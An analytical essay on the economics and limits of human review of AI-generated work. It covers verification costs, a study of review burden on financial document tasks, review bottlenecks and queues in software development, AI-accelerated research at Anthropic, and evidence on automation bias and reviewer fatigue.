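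The theory's main model holds the wage fixed, so losing experienced people always makes checking more expensive. In an extension where pay rises faster than experience, the formula implies that losing them makes checking cheaper. Neither version accounts for the quality of the check. A junior analyst without the domain knowledge to look for the warehouse may miss it even if given 120 hours instead of 12.

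Catalini and colleagues then sort tasks by whether an agent costs less than a person and whether checking costs less than the *verification budget*, the most that anyone will pay to make sure the result is safe to use. This gives four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent is cheaper** | Safe industrial zone: code with thorough tests | Runaway risk zone: a persuasive investment recommendation |
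| **A person is cheaper** | Human artisan zone: mending a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: choosing a new chief executive |

They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first widely used products of generative AI because people could check them in seconds. They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where firms can produce output cheaply and have a reason to use it unchecked.

Their *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can affordably check. Suppose that agents are cheaper for 60 tasks out of 100 and that people can affordably check 50. The gap is 10 percentage points. But if only 30 tasks meet both conditions, the other 30 that agents do more cheaply are in the runaway risk zone, which is three times the gap. The other 20 that people can check are ones agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues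 recognise this, and say that the gap can even be negative. They don't estimate how many real tasks fall into each zone.

### Whether a long wait is a checking cost

The formula multiplies an expert's wage by the whole delay, as if the expert did nothing else in the meantime. Suppose the manufacturer needs a year to find out whether its supplier can deliver the goods it has paid for. By the formula, a junior analyst's check would cost $120,000 (2,000 working hours at $60 an hour), although the three hours spent on the filings cost $180.

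Catalini and colleagues defend the larger kind of figure by arguing that checking includes "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected". A venture capital partner who approves an investment has to answer for it for years, even if reading the proposal took an afternoon. This liability is a real cost, but the expert's wage seems a poor measure of it, because the formula gives the same result for an investment of $10,000 as for one of $10 million if the liability lasts equally long.

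It seems better to separate the time spent checking from the harm done by a missed defect, as Lijo does, even if that harm grows during a long wait, because the two have different remedies. Better search tools could shorten the analyst's three hours but not the year of exposure. The manufacturer could reduce its exposure by paying in instalments or buying insurance.

An output can also take a lot of work to check even when the wait is short. Nobody has to wait to check the number in the PDF, because it was there before the model read it, but somebody still has to find the table. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of discovery through AI, instead makes the cost of checking depend on the length of the output, and allows it to rise faster than the length. This suits a long report better than Catalini and colleagues' formula does, but it would put the cost of checking a one-line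 investment recommendation close to zero.

A long delay before results are known makes checking harder indirectly, because it stops people from learning. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the expert's opportunity to learn its regularities, and that the expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to it. Someone who learns the results of decisions years later, mixed up with the effects of luck, may gain little useful experience from a long career. Delay also makes it hard for an organisation to measure its AI's error rate, since it can't count an investment recommendation as sound until the investment has had time to fail.

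### Ahuja's measurement of review burden

Catalini and colleagues' formula is not based on data. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026), an independent researcher, measured a narrower quantity, the share of a model's output that a person would still have to inspect in six kinds of financial document work. Ahuja calls this share the *review burden*.

The six tasks were copying twelve fields from a fund document, screening names against a list, reconciling a balance with a log of transactions, classifying clients under EU investment rules, summarising a filing with sources, and comparing terms across four filings. Four models from different families did each task in three set-ups. The plain set-up only asked for the work. The second also required a source and a stated level of confidence for each item, and told the model to decline where the document did not support an answer. The third added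 a pass in which the model checked its own output against the source. Ahuja ran each of the 72 resulting configurations three times, which produced 5,093 scored items in total.

A configuration passed as a demonstration if it got everything right once, on one case, and 57 of the 72 did. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, identical answers to identical inputs, genuine citations, and stated confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Only 32 configurations met it. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but failed the production standard, 22 missed the accuracy requirement. The other three failed only because they gave different answers to the same input, which a single demonstration cannot reveal.

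| Task | Accuracy across all models and set-ups |
|---|---|
| Copying fields | 100% |
| Screening names | 98.3% |
| Summarising with sources | 96.4% |
| Classifying clients | 88.9% |
| Comparing filings | 88.1% |
| Reconciling balances | 79.9% |

The figures for summaries and comparisons are generous, because Ahuja's scoring checked only whether the quoted passages or numbers appeared in the filings. The low score for reconciliation comes largely from one open-weight model (one anyone can download), which scored 31.9%, while the other three averaged about 96%. The weak model was no better than chance at saying whether a balance reconciled, and it was right about the size of the discrepancy far less often. A demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question could easily have made it look competent.

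To calculate the review burden, Ahuja assumed that reviewers start with the items the model is least confident about and stop at a set level of confidence. He chose that level using half of the cases, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of items, and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Share of items to review | Configurations within the 1% tolerance | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
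| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The plain tool's burden was 100% because it stated no confidence, so the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything. It was slightly more accurate than the other set-ups (96.2%, compared with 94.8% for each of the others). Ahuja says that the 100% is not an artefact of the method, but the figure depends on the assumption that reviewers can sort items only by the model's stated confidence. A firm could also sort them by task. No model made a mistake in copying fields, so a firm that had established this through audits could reasonably stop reviewing copied fields.

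Stated confidence halved the checking burden even though it was only a weak signal of whether an item was correct. When outputs came with sources and stated confidence, a correct item had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries, the figure across set-ups was only 52%. Because the signal is so weak, a confidence cut-off that works on one batch can let too many errors through on the next, as happened in three of the 20 configurations.

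Self-checking reduced the share of items needing review a little further, to 44%, but failed in four configurations. Ahuja describes it as the only set-up that did not hold the error tolerance, but by his own count the difference between three failures and four is a single configuration, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear whether self-checking reduced the need for review. When Ahuja chose the cut-offs knowing where the errors were, self-checking required review of 47% of items, compared with 40% without it. The 44% may therefore partly reflect cut-offs that were too lenient. Self-checking did make citations slightly more reliable, raising the share of cited passages that were in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%.

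Giving reviewers too much confidence in a draft can be worse than giving them none. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo told the reviewers that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through.

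No people took part in Ahuja's study, so a 49% review burden does not mean that review takes 49% of the time. The least confident items may well be the slowest to check. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. The sample is small (six tasks, four models and three runs), and the production standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs.

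A bigger limitation is that Ahuja used a script to generate the documents for four of the tasks. This made the right answers certain, but the documents were cleaner than real ones. All 32 configurations that met the production standard were on these tasks, and none of the 24 tested on real filings met it.

Even with synthetic documents, the answer key contained an error. One client's figures fell below every threshold in the rules, but the key classified the client as if the figures met them. Two models lost marks for giving the right answer, and a third had a perfect score because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check in the study passed. Ahuja found the error by investigating a result that looked implausible.

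## How a slow review stage limits a whole organisation

Once the analyst has checked the supplier brief, the head of finance takes another two hours to review it before the manufacturer pays anyone. Without AI, the analyst spent eight hours on the brief, so the whole process took ten. With a model's draft, the analyst finishes in three hours, which is 2.7 times as fast. But the review still takes two hours, so the whole process takes five hours and is only twice as fast.

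Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If people can speed up a share p of the total time, and that part becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Here p is 0.8 and s is 2.67, which gives 2. If the analyst's part took no time at all, the speedup would be 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, and no better model could raise it further. The ceiling of 3.56 on GDPval's office tasks comes from the same arithmetic.

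Amdahl's law describes a single job going through its stages in turn. An organisation has many jobs under way at once, with different people at each stage, so its output is limited by the stage that can handle the fewest jobs. Three analysts with AI could check eight briefs a day, but a head of finance who did nothing but review them would get through four. The manufacturer would therefore get four briefs a day, even if it hired a fourth analyst. Economists call a limiting stage like this review a *weak link*.

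### Queues for review

Review starts to delay work well before reviewers run out of capacity. Take a reviewer who can do ten reviews a day on average, with work that arrives at random and takes varying amounts of time to review. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, the mean time from arrival to finished review, in days, is

1 / (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day).

| Arrivals per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to a finished review | Mean number waiting or under review |
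|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% | No steady level | No steady level |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, a rise of only 19%, makes each item take four times as long to get through review. Delays build up because a reviewer can't save idle hours from a quiet morning for the afternoon, when six items arrive together. A busier reviewer has fewer quiet spells in which to catch up.

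If 12 items arrive each day and the reviewer can finish 10, the backlog grows by about two items a day. After a month of 20 working days, it amounts to four days of work. If a company set out to double its pull requests, as one software firm has done, and went from 8 a day to 16, this reviewer could still finish only 10, so finished work would rise by just 25%.

The model probably overestimates the delays in a well-run office. If every review took exactly the same time, the mean time at 9.5 arrivals a day would be about one day instead of two, and if work also arrived at even intervals, there would be no waiting unless more than ten items arrived a day. Raising capacity from ten reviews a day to eleven would cut the mean time at 9.5 arrivals from two days to two-thirds of a day. The model also assumes that reviewers are as careful when nineteen items are waiting as when one is.

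### From code to releases

Software is a good place to look for weak links because GitHub, the main platform where programmers store and share code, records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and confidential Microsoft data on who used its Copilot tools. They compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code on a programmer's own computer, write and edit code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work through a whole task on their own and then submit a pull request.

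Demirer and colleagues ran a *matched event study*. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never adopted it, had been about as active, and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They then compared each pair's weekly output from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. They took the comparison group from the previous year because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. New users tend to experiment heavily at first, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30.

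| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

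Developers who adopted all three generations would, by these estimates, make 180% more commits, work on 50% more projects and publish 30% more releases.

People may adopt new tools just when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting increase in commits. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a 23% increase, though Docker may itself make developers more productive. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the 109% increase for supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

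The fall from 180% to 30% is less reliable than either figure on its own. The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers, and only its figure for commits includes autonomous agents. Without those agents, the comparison is between 145% more commits and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues could measure the effect on releases only for the minority of developers who had published one in the weeks before adoption. When they analysed supervised work with each tool separately, Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimates for Copilot and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as many improvements in each without raising its count.

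The table also shows roughly where the gains disappear. With autocomplete, the gain had shrunk to 11% by the time developers opened pull requests and was 10% at release. Almost all of the loss came before anyone else reviewed the code, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain it. With supervised agents, the gain fell from 65% at the pull request to 20% at release, as one would expect if review or a later step were holding work back, but the study did not measure how long reviewers took. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that some human bottlenecks are "technical and mechanical tasks" that AI does not yet do well. An organisation could remove those bottlenecks without finding anyone with better judgement.

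### A production model with human review

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort. Where an agent does a stage's work, the amount that counts is the smaller of two quantities:

min(a, φh).

Here a is what the agent produces, h is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is how much they can review in an hour. If a reviewer has five hours and can review two pull requests an hour, only ten of an agent's fifty pull requests add value. An agent that writes clearer code raises φ. If φ had no limit, the agent would not need a reviewer. In this model, unreviewed work is assumed to be worthless, though some firms do use it.

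How much of a gain gets through to the next stage depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Buses and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a company with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh bus. If the stage before produces A times as much while effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

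(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The upstream share, θ, is roughly the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an upstream share of one half, doubling the upstream output gives

(0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

an increase of 21%. Doubling it again brings the increase to only 25%. As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and leaves 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Even an infinite supply of drafts would therefore raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

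That ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. It would be 100% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 700% at 0.75, and there would be no ceiling at 1 or above. The estimate of 0.25 comes only from the autocomplete results. Demirer and colleagues chose the values of σ and θ that best fitted those results, assuming both are the same at every stage, and they call the exercise suggestive. The gains from autocomplete barely shrank after the pull request, so the estimate mostly reflects how programmers turn their own code into finished changes, and it may not apply to review by other people.

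The best-fitting upstream share was 0.75, not one half. With that value at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, the formula gives an increase in releases of only about 9.5%, even with unlimited code. Autocomplete, which roughly tripled the code, should already have raised releases by 9%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, so if the model is right, the agents must have done more than write code faster. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the agents' larger effects on commits and pull requests. They expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the process as tools improve.

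The formula also holds human effort fixed at each stage, although programmers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. If coding takes half of everyone's time and then comes to take no time, programmers who move to the other half of the work can finish twice as much, even when coding and the other work must stay in fixed proportions. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues similarly that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck for Anthropic's programmers, faster coding can raise their total output of code only by a limited amount. Turning code writers into reviewers moves a firm from near the 26% towards the doubling.

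### A shortage of users

More software reached the public in 2025 and 2026, but people didn't use more of it. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several large stores and measured how much people used them in their first three months. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New releases on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after years of decline, while those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

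In the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, total use of each month's new apps was flat or falling, and a larger share of those apps had almost no users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Scarce human work may still explain this. Developers have to test and improve an app before it is worth using, and AI may have made publishing apps easier without making that work easier. But limits on people's time and on the number of places near the top of search results could also explain it. Even if the new apps are as good as the old ones, they would be dividing the same number of users. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data. They also had barely a year of data on apps from the period of coding agents, which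 may be too short for users to find the good ones.

Whether review or demand is scarce affects what an organisation should spend money on. Another reviewer will produce more value if review is scarce, but will approve work that nobody wants if demand is. For example, if the manufacturer has only six large advances to consider in a month, a seventh supplier brief is useless however well somebody checks it.

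### Liang's model of human effort

Jacky Liang's *The Novelty Bottleneck* asks whether people's share of the work shrinks as agents take on larger tasks. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. People also spend time checking the output, correcting it and dividing the task into parts that an agent can handle. If each of these takes a fixed average amount of time per decision, total human effort is

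H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort.

A better agent reduces the human effort needed per decision. If specifying one decision takes one unit of effort, then in one of Liang's simulations, where 30% of decisions are new to the agent, a weaker agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a stronger one needs 0.36. Of that 0.36, 0.30 goes to telling the agent what to do, so most of the remaining work is specification and little is checking. The simulations work through Liang's assumptions, so they are not evidence that real work behaves this way. Liang acknowledges that the proportional rule follows almost directly from those assumptions.

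The rule is also a weaker limit than it may seem. If better agents cut human effort per decision to a tenth, the same people could direct ten times as much work, even though each task would still need human effort in proportion to its size. Liang makes the same point and calls such a gain enormous.

AI agents speed up teams less than individuals, because team members have to coordinate their work and agents give them more work to coordinate. Liang calculates how fast a team can finish a project of 5,000 decisions. Under illustrative assumptions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. If agents make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units. The project then uses about a tenth of the labour but finishes less than twice as fast.

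Two of Liang's assumptions look particularly open to challenge. The first is that each decision is separate. A single instruction to leave one-off gains out of every operating margin would settle the same question in fifty supplier briefs, and Liang accepts that such rules can greatly reduce the effort of specification. The second is that people have to inspect output in proportion to its length. Liang recognises that tests and machine-checked proofs already remove this need where they apply, but sampling can too. In Lijo's example, 352 clean drafts were enough to establish a low error rate, whether the organisation then ordered a thousand more drafts of the same kind or a million. Liang argues that learning how far to trust an agent takes experience in proportion to the task, but that seems wrong for repetitive work.

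The third assumption is that agents don't learn during a task. Suppose instead that an agent learns from each answer, so that its chance of needing help is 1 on the first decision, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on. A person would then answer about 7.5 questions in a task of 1,000 decisions and only 8.2 in a task of 2,000. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March that no current system learned this way.

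Liang also argues that people must keep stepping in because small errors add up over a long task. An agent that gets 99% of decisions right has only a 37% chance of making a hundred without a mistake. For an 80% chance of no errors between checks, a person must check the work once every 22 decisions. By Liang's formula, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time needs a check only every 223 decisions, so the number of checks falls roughly in proportion to the error rate. This conflicts with Liang's claim that better agents reduce the frequency of checks only slowly.

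### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that these limits can be weak comes from Anthropic, a company that develops AI. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

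The estimate could be far off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the doubling is real, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or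 four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Even by Cotra's account, most of a tenfold gain in labour does not reach the finished model. But she attributes the loss to a shortage of computing power for experiments and to harder research problems, and does not include review in her calculation. She also assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing power, so progress has no ceiling in her model. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal shares, no increase in labour could raise progress by more than 26%. Cotra's inputs differ from those of Demirer and colleagues, so both figures could be right.

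AI research is unusually well suited to benefit from AI. When a researcher changes how a model learns, a benchmark can measure much of the result without anyone reading the model's output, and a company competing to build the best model can use almost every improvement it finds. A law firm or a finance department has fewer such tests, and its customers may not want twice as many documents.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Anthropic was evidently able to double its pace of progress with people still in the process. If the pace of progress behaves like the speed of a single job, Amdahl's law implies that the steps nobody has sped up took at most half of the original time. If they took close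 to half, Anthropic has little more to gain until it shortens them, but if they took much less, there is room for several more doublings. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

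## What happens to reviewers when output grows

Reviewers can keep a queue short by reading less closely or letting some items through unread, but this makes the checking worse. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized business software company through such a change.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they each merged per month within a year. They could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit. He and colleagues examined the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

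Developers had started using AI at different times, which allowed He and colleagues to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. They took the change in each developer's output after first using AI and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the new target. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

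The size of the effect is far from certain. Developers chose how heavily to use AI, and the most productive may have used it most. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

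| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Because the total grew so much, these percentages make the reviewers look less busy than they were. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Meanwhile, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention to give, and most of the extra output went through without it. (An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, if the reviewer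 finds nothing wrong.)

Close review did not get faster either. Before volume rose sharply, 90% of the pull requests that got a written comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review, and the company eventually let AI approve some changes by itself.

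He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

These measures could easily miss a decline in quality. The merge rate is a poor guide to quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and reversals include only the mistakes somebody noticed and chose to undo. Neither covers failures in live service, defects nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to change later. Less reassuringly, by April 2026 AI use in the study was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether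 the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones.

### Why attention fails under load

When errors are rare, a reviewer's checks seldom find anything. After twenty sound briefs, the analyst has spent days finding no errors, and the twenty-first brief looks just like the others. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes research on automation, going back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which suggests that people watch reliable systems less closely and that people who only supervise lose the practice they would need to step in. By Lijo's reasoning, checking less can be sensible if the reviewer knows the error rate. But a reviewer who checks less because nothing has gone wrong lately may only have been lucky for a short time.

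*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that look for security flaws, calls them errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Approving the advance because the brief recommends it would be an error of commission, and never asking about the supplier's cash would be an error of omission. In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their limited attention. If they are right, a reviewer with more tasks to attend to should be more likely to accept a machine's output.

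Switching between tasks also takes up attention. A reviewer has to understand the code around a change before judging it, then start again with the next one. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) spoke to developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Some complained about this switching, while others saw it as an ordinary part of the job. The study did not measure how many errors it causes.

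Reviewers may also check less carefully because they believe something else has already checked the work. Fahn and Li point to evidence that people scrutinise work less when an algorithm makes the first check. This could explain some of the approvals without comment at the company He and colleagues studied, where automated tools were reviewing most pull requests by the end, but the records cannot show what reviewers were thinking. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of those who answered said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

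### How often people catch AI's mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, supervise a coding agent through two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that failed an automatic test, and one with a *silent defect*, which passed the test but broke a requirement in the written brief. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

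Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that looking for longer would have caught more. Those who caught the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Tracking keystrokes could therefore make the most careful reviewers look idle.

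Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that were separated from the failure by one correct solution. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, so these participants had much more reason to be suspicious than someone whose AI is usually right. They also had less at stake than a reviewer at work and did not already know the code.

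Doctors know their field, but they too missed errors in AI drafts. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, Medical Economics reports. Even a physician who caught each error 80% of the time would have a 59% chance of missing at least one of the four, so the result is not as bad as it sounds.

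Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, an article on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in these notes were common, and a clinician who was in the room can often recognise a wrong word. The article adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. The warehouse sale missing from the supplier brief was an omission of this kind.

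*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects medical experts who use AI. The experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in an image was above a threshold, first by themselves and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. These harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments whether or not the experts were short of time, but their estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

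The effort of objecting also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more wrong figures through. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Code reviewers face a similar choice, since approving a change takes one click but rejecting it means explaining the problem and probably reviewing the change again.

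### How reviewers change with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of growing carelessness in 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests on GitHub, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Yu and colleagues also pooled everyone's reviews by experience and found a rise from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, though frequent reviewers may count for more in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

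Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments reflects habit more than well-founded trust. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less. The agents' code may have improved, since they received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality.

Other data from GitHub point in the opposite direction. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the accepted pull requests from agents in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share was about 14%, the same as for human pull requests. Both findings could be true, because more pull requests could get a review while each reviewer approves more readily. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that their results depend on what counts as review. In 40.1% of cases, the only person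 who examined an agent's work was the one who had asked for it, and whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's depends on how those cases are counted.

People on public projects started to review agents' work more often, while the company that set a target reviewed a smaller share of its changes. Human review therefore doesn't have to fall when agents write more code. The company's target may explain the difference, because it rewarded merging and not checking, but two cases are too few to be sure.

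### What reviewers say about fatigue

BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. Those whose work with AI needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Fortune (2026). According to UNLEASH (2026), 14% of workers said they had experienced "brain fry", which the study defines as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. Compared with the others, they had 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. Because these figures come from a survey, they can show how tired workers felt but not how many errors got past them.

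The figures on errors also come from a survey, and tired people may remember their mistakes differently or have had harder jobs to begin with. The 14% includes people worn out by using AI as well as by checking it. The CHRO Association notes that in the same study, using AI for routine tasks was associated with less burnout, though not with less mental fatigue.

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company about code review, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Most of the interviewees had heavy review loads. The table shows how respondents compared review now with review before people began writing code with AI.

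| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree, or say it has increased | Disagree, or say it has decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Feeling mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| Less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
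| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Descriptions that lack the context a reviewer needs | 20% | 47% |

Newman and colleagues put most of these questions to only about 240 to 320 of their respondents, and 9% of the people they emailed took part. Still, the answers fit what He and colleagues measured at another company, where the typical reviewer's extra work consisted mostly of approvals without comment. One interviewee said that people waiting for reviews "want an approval, they don't want a review".

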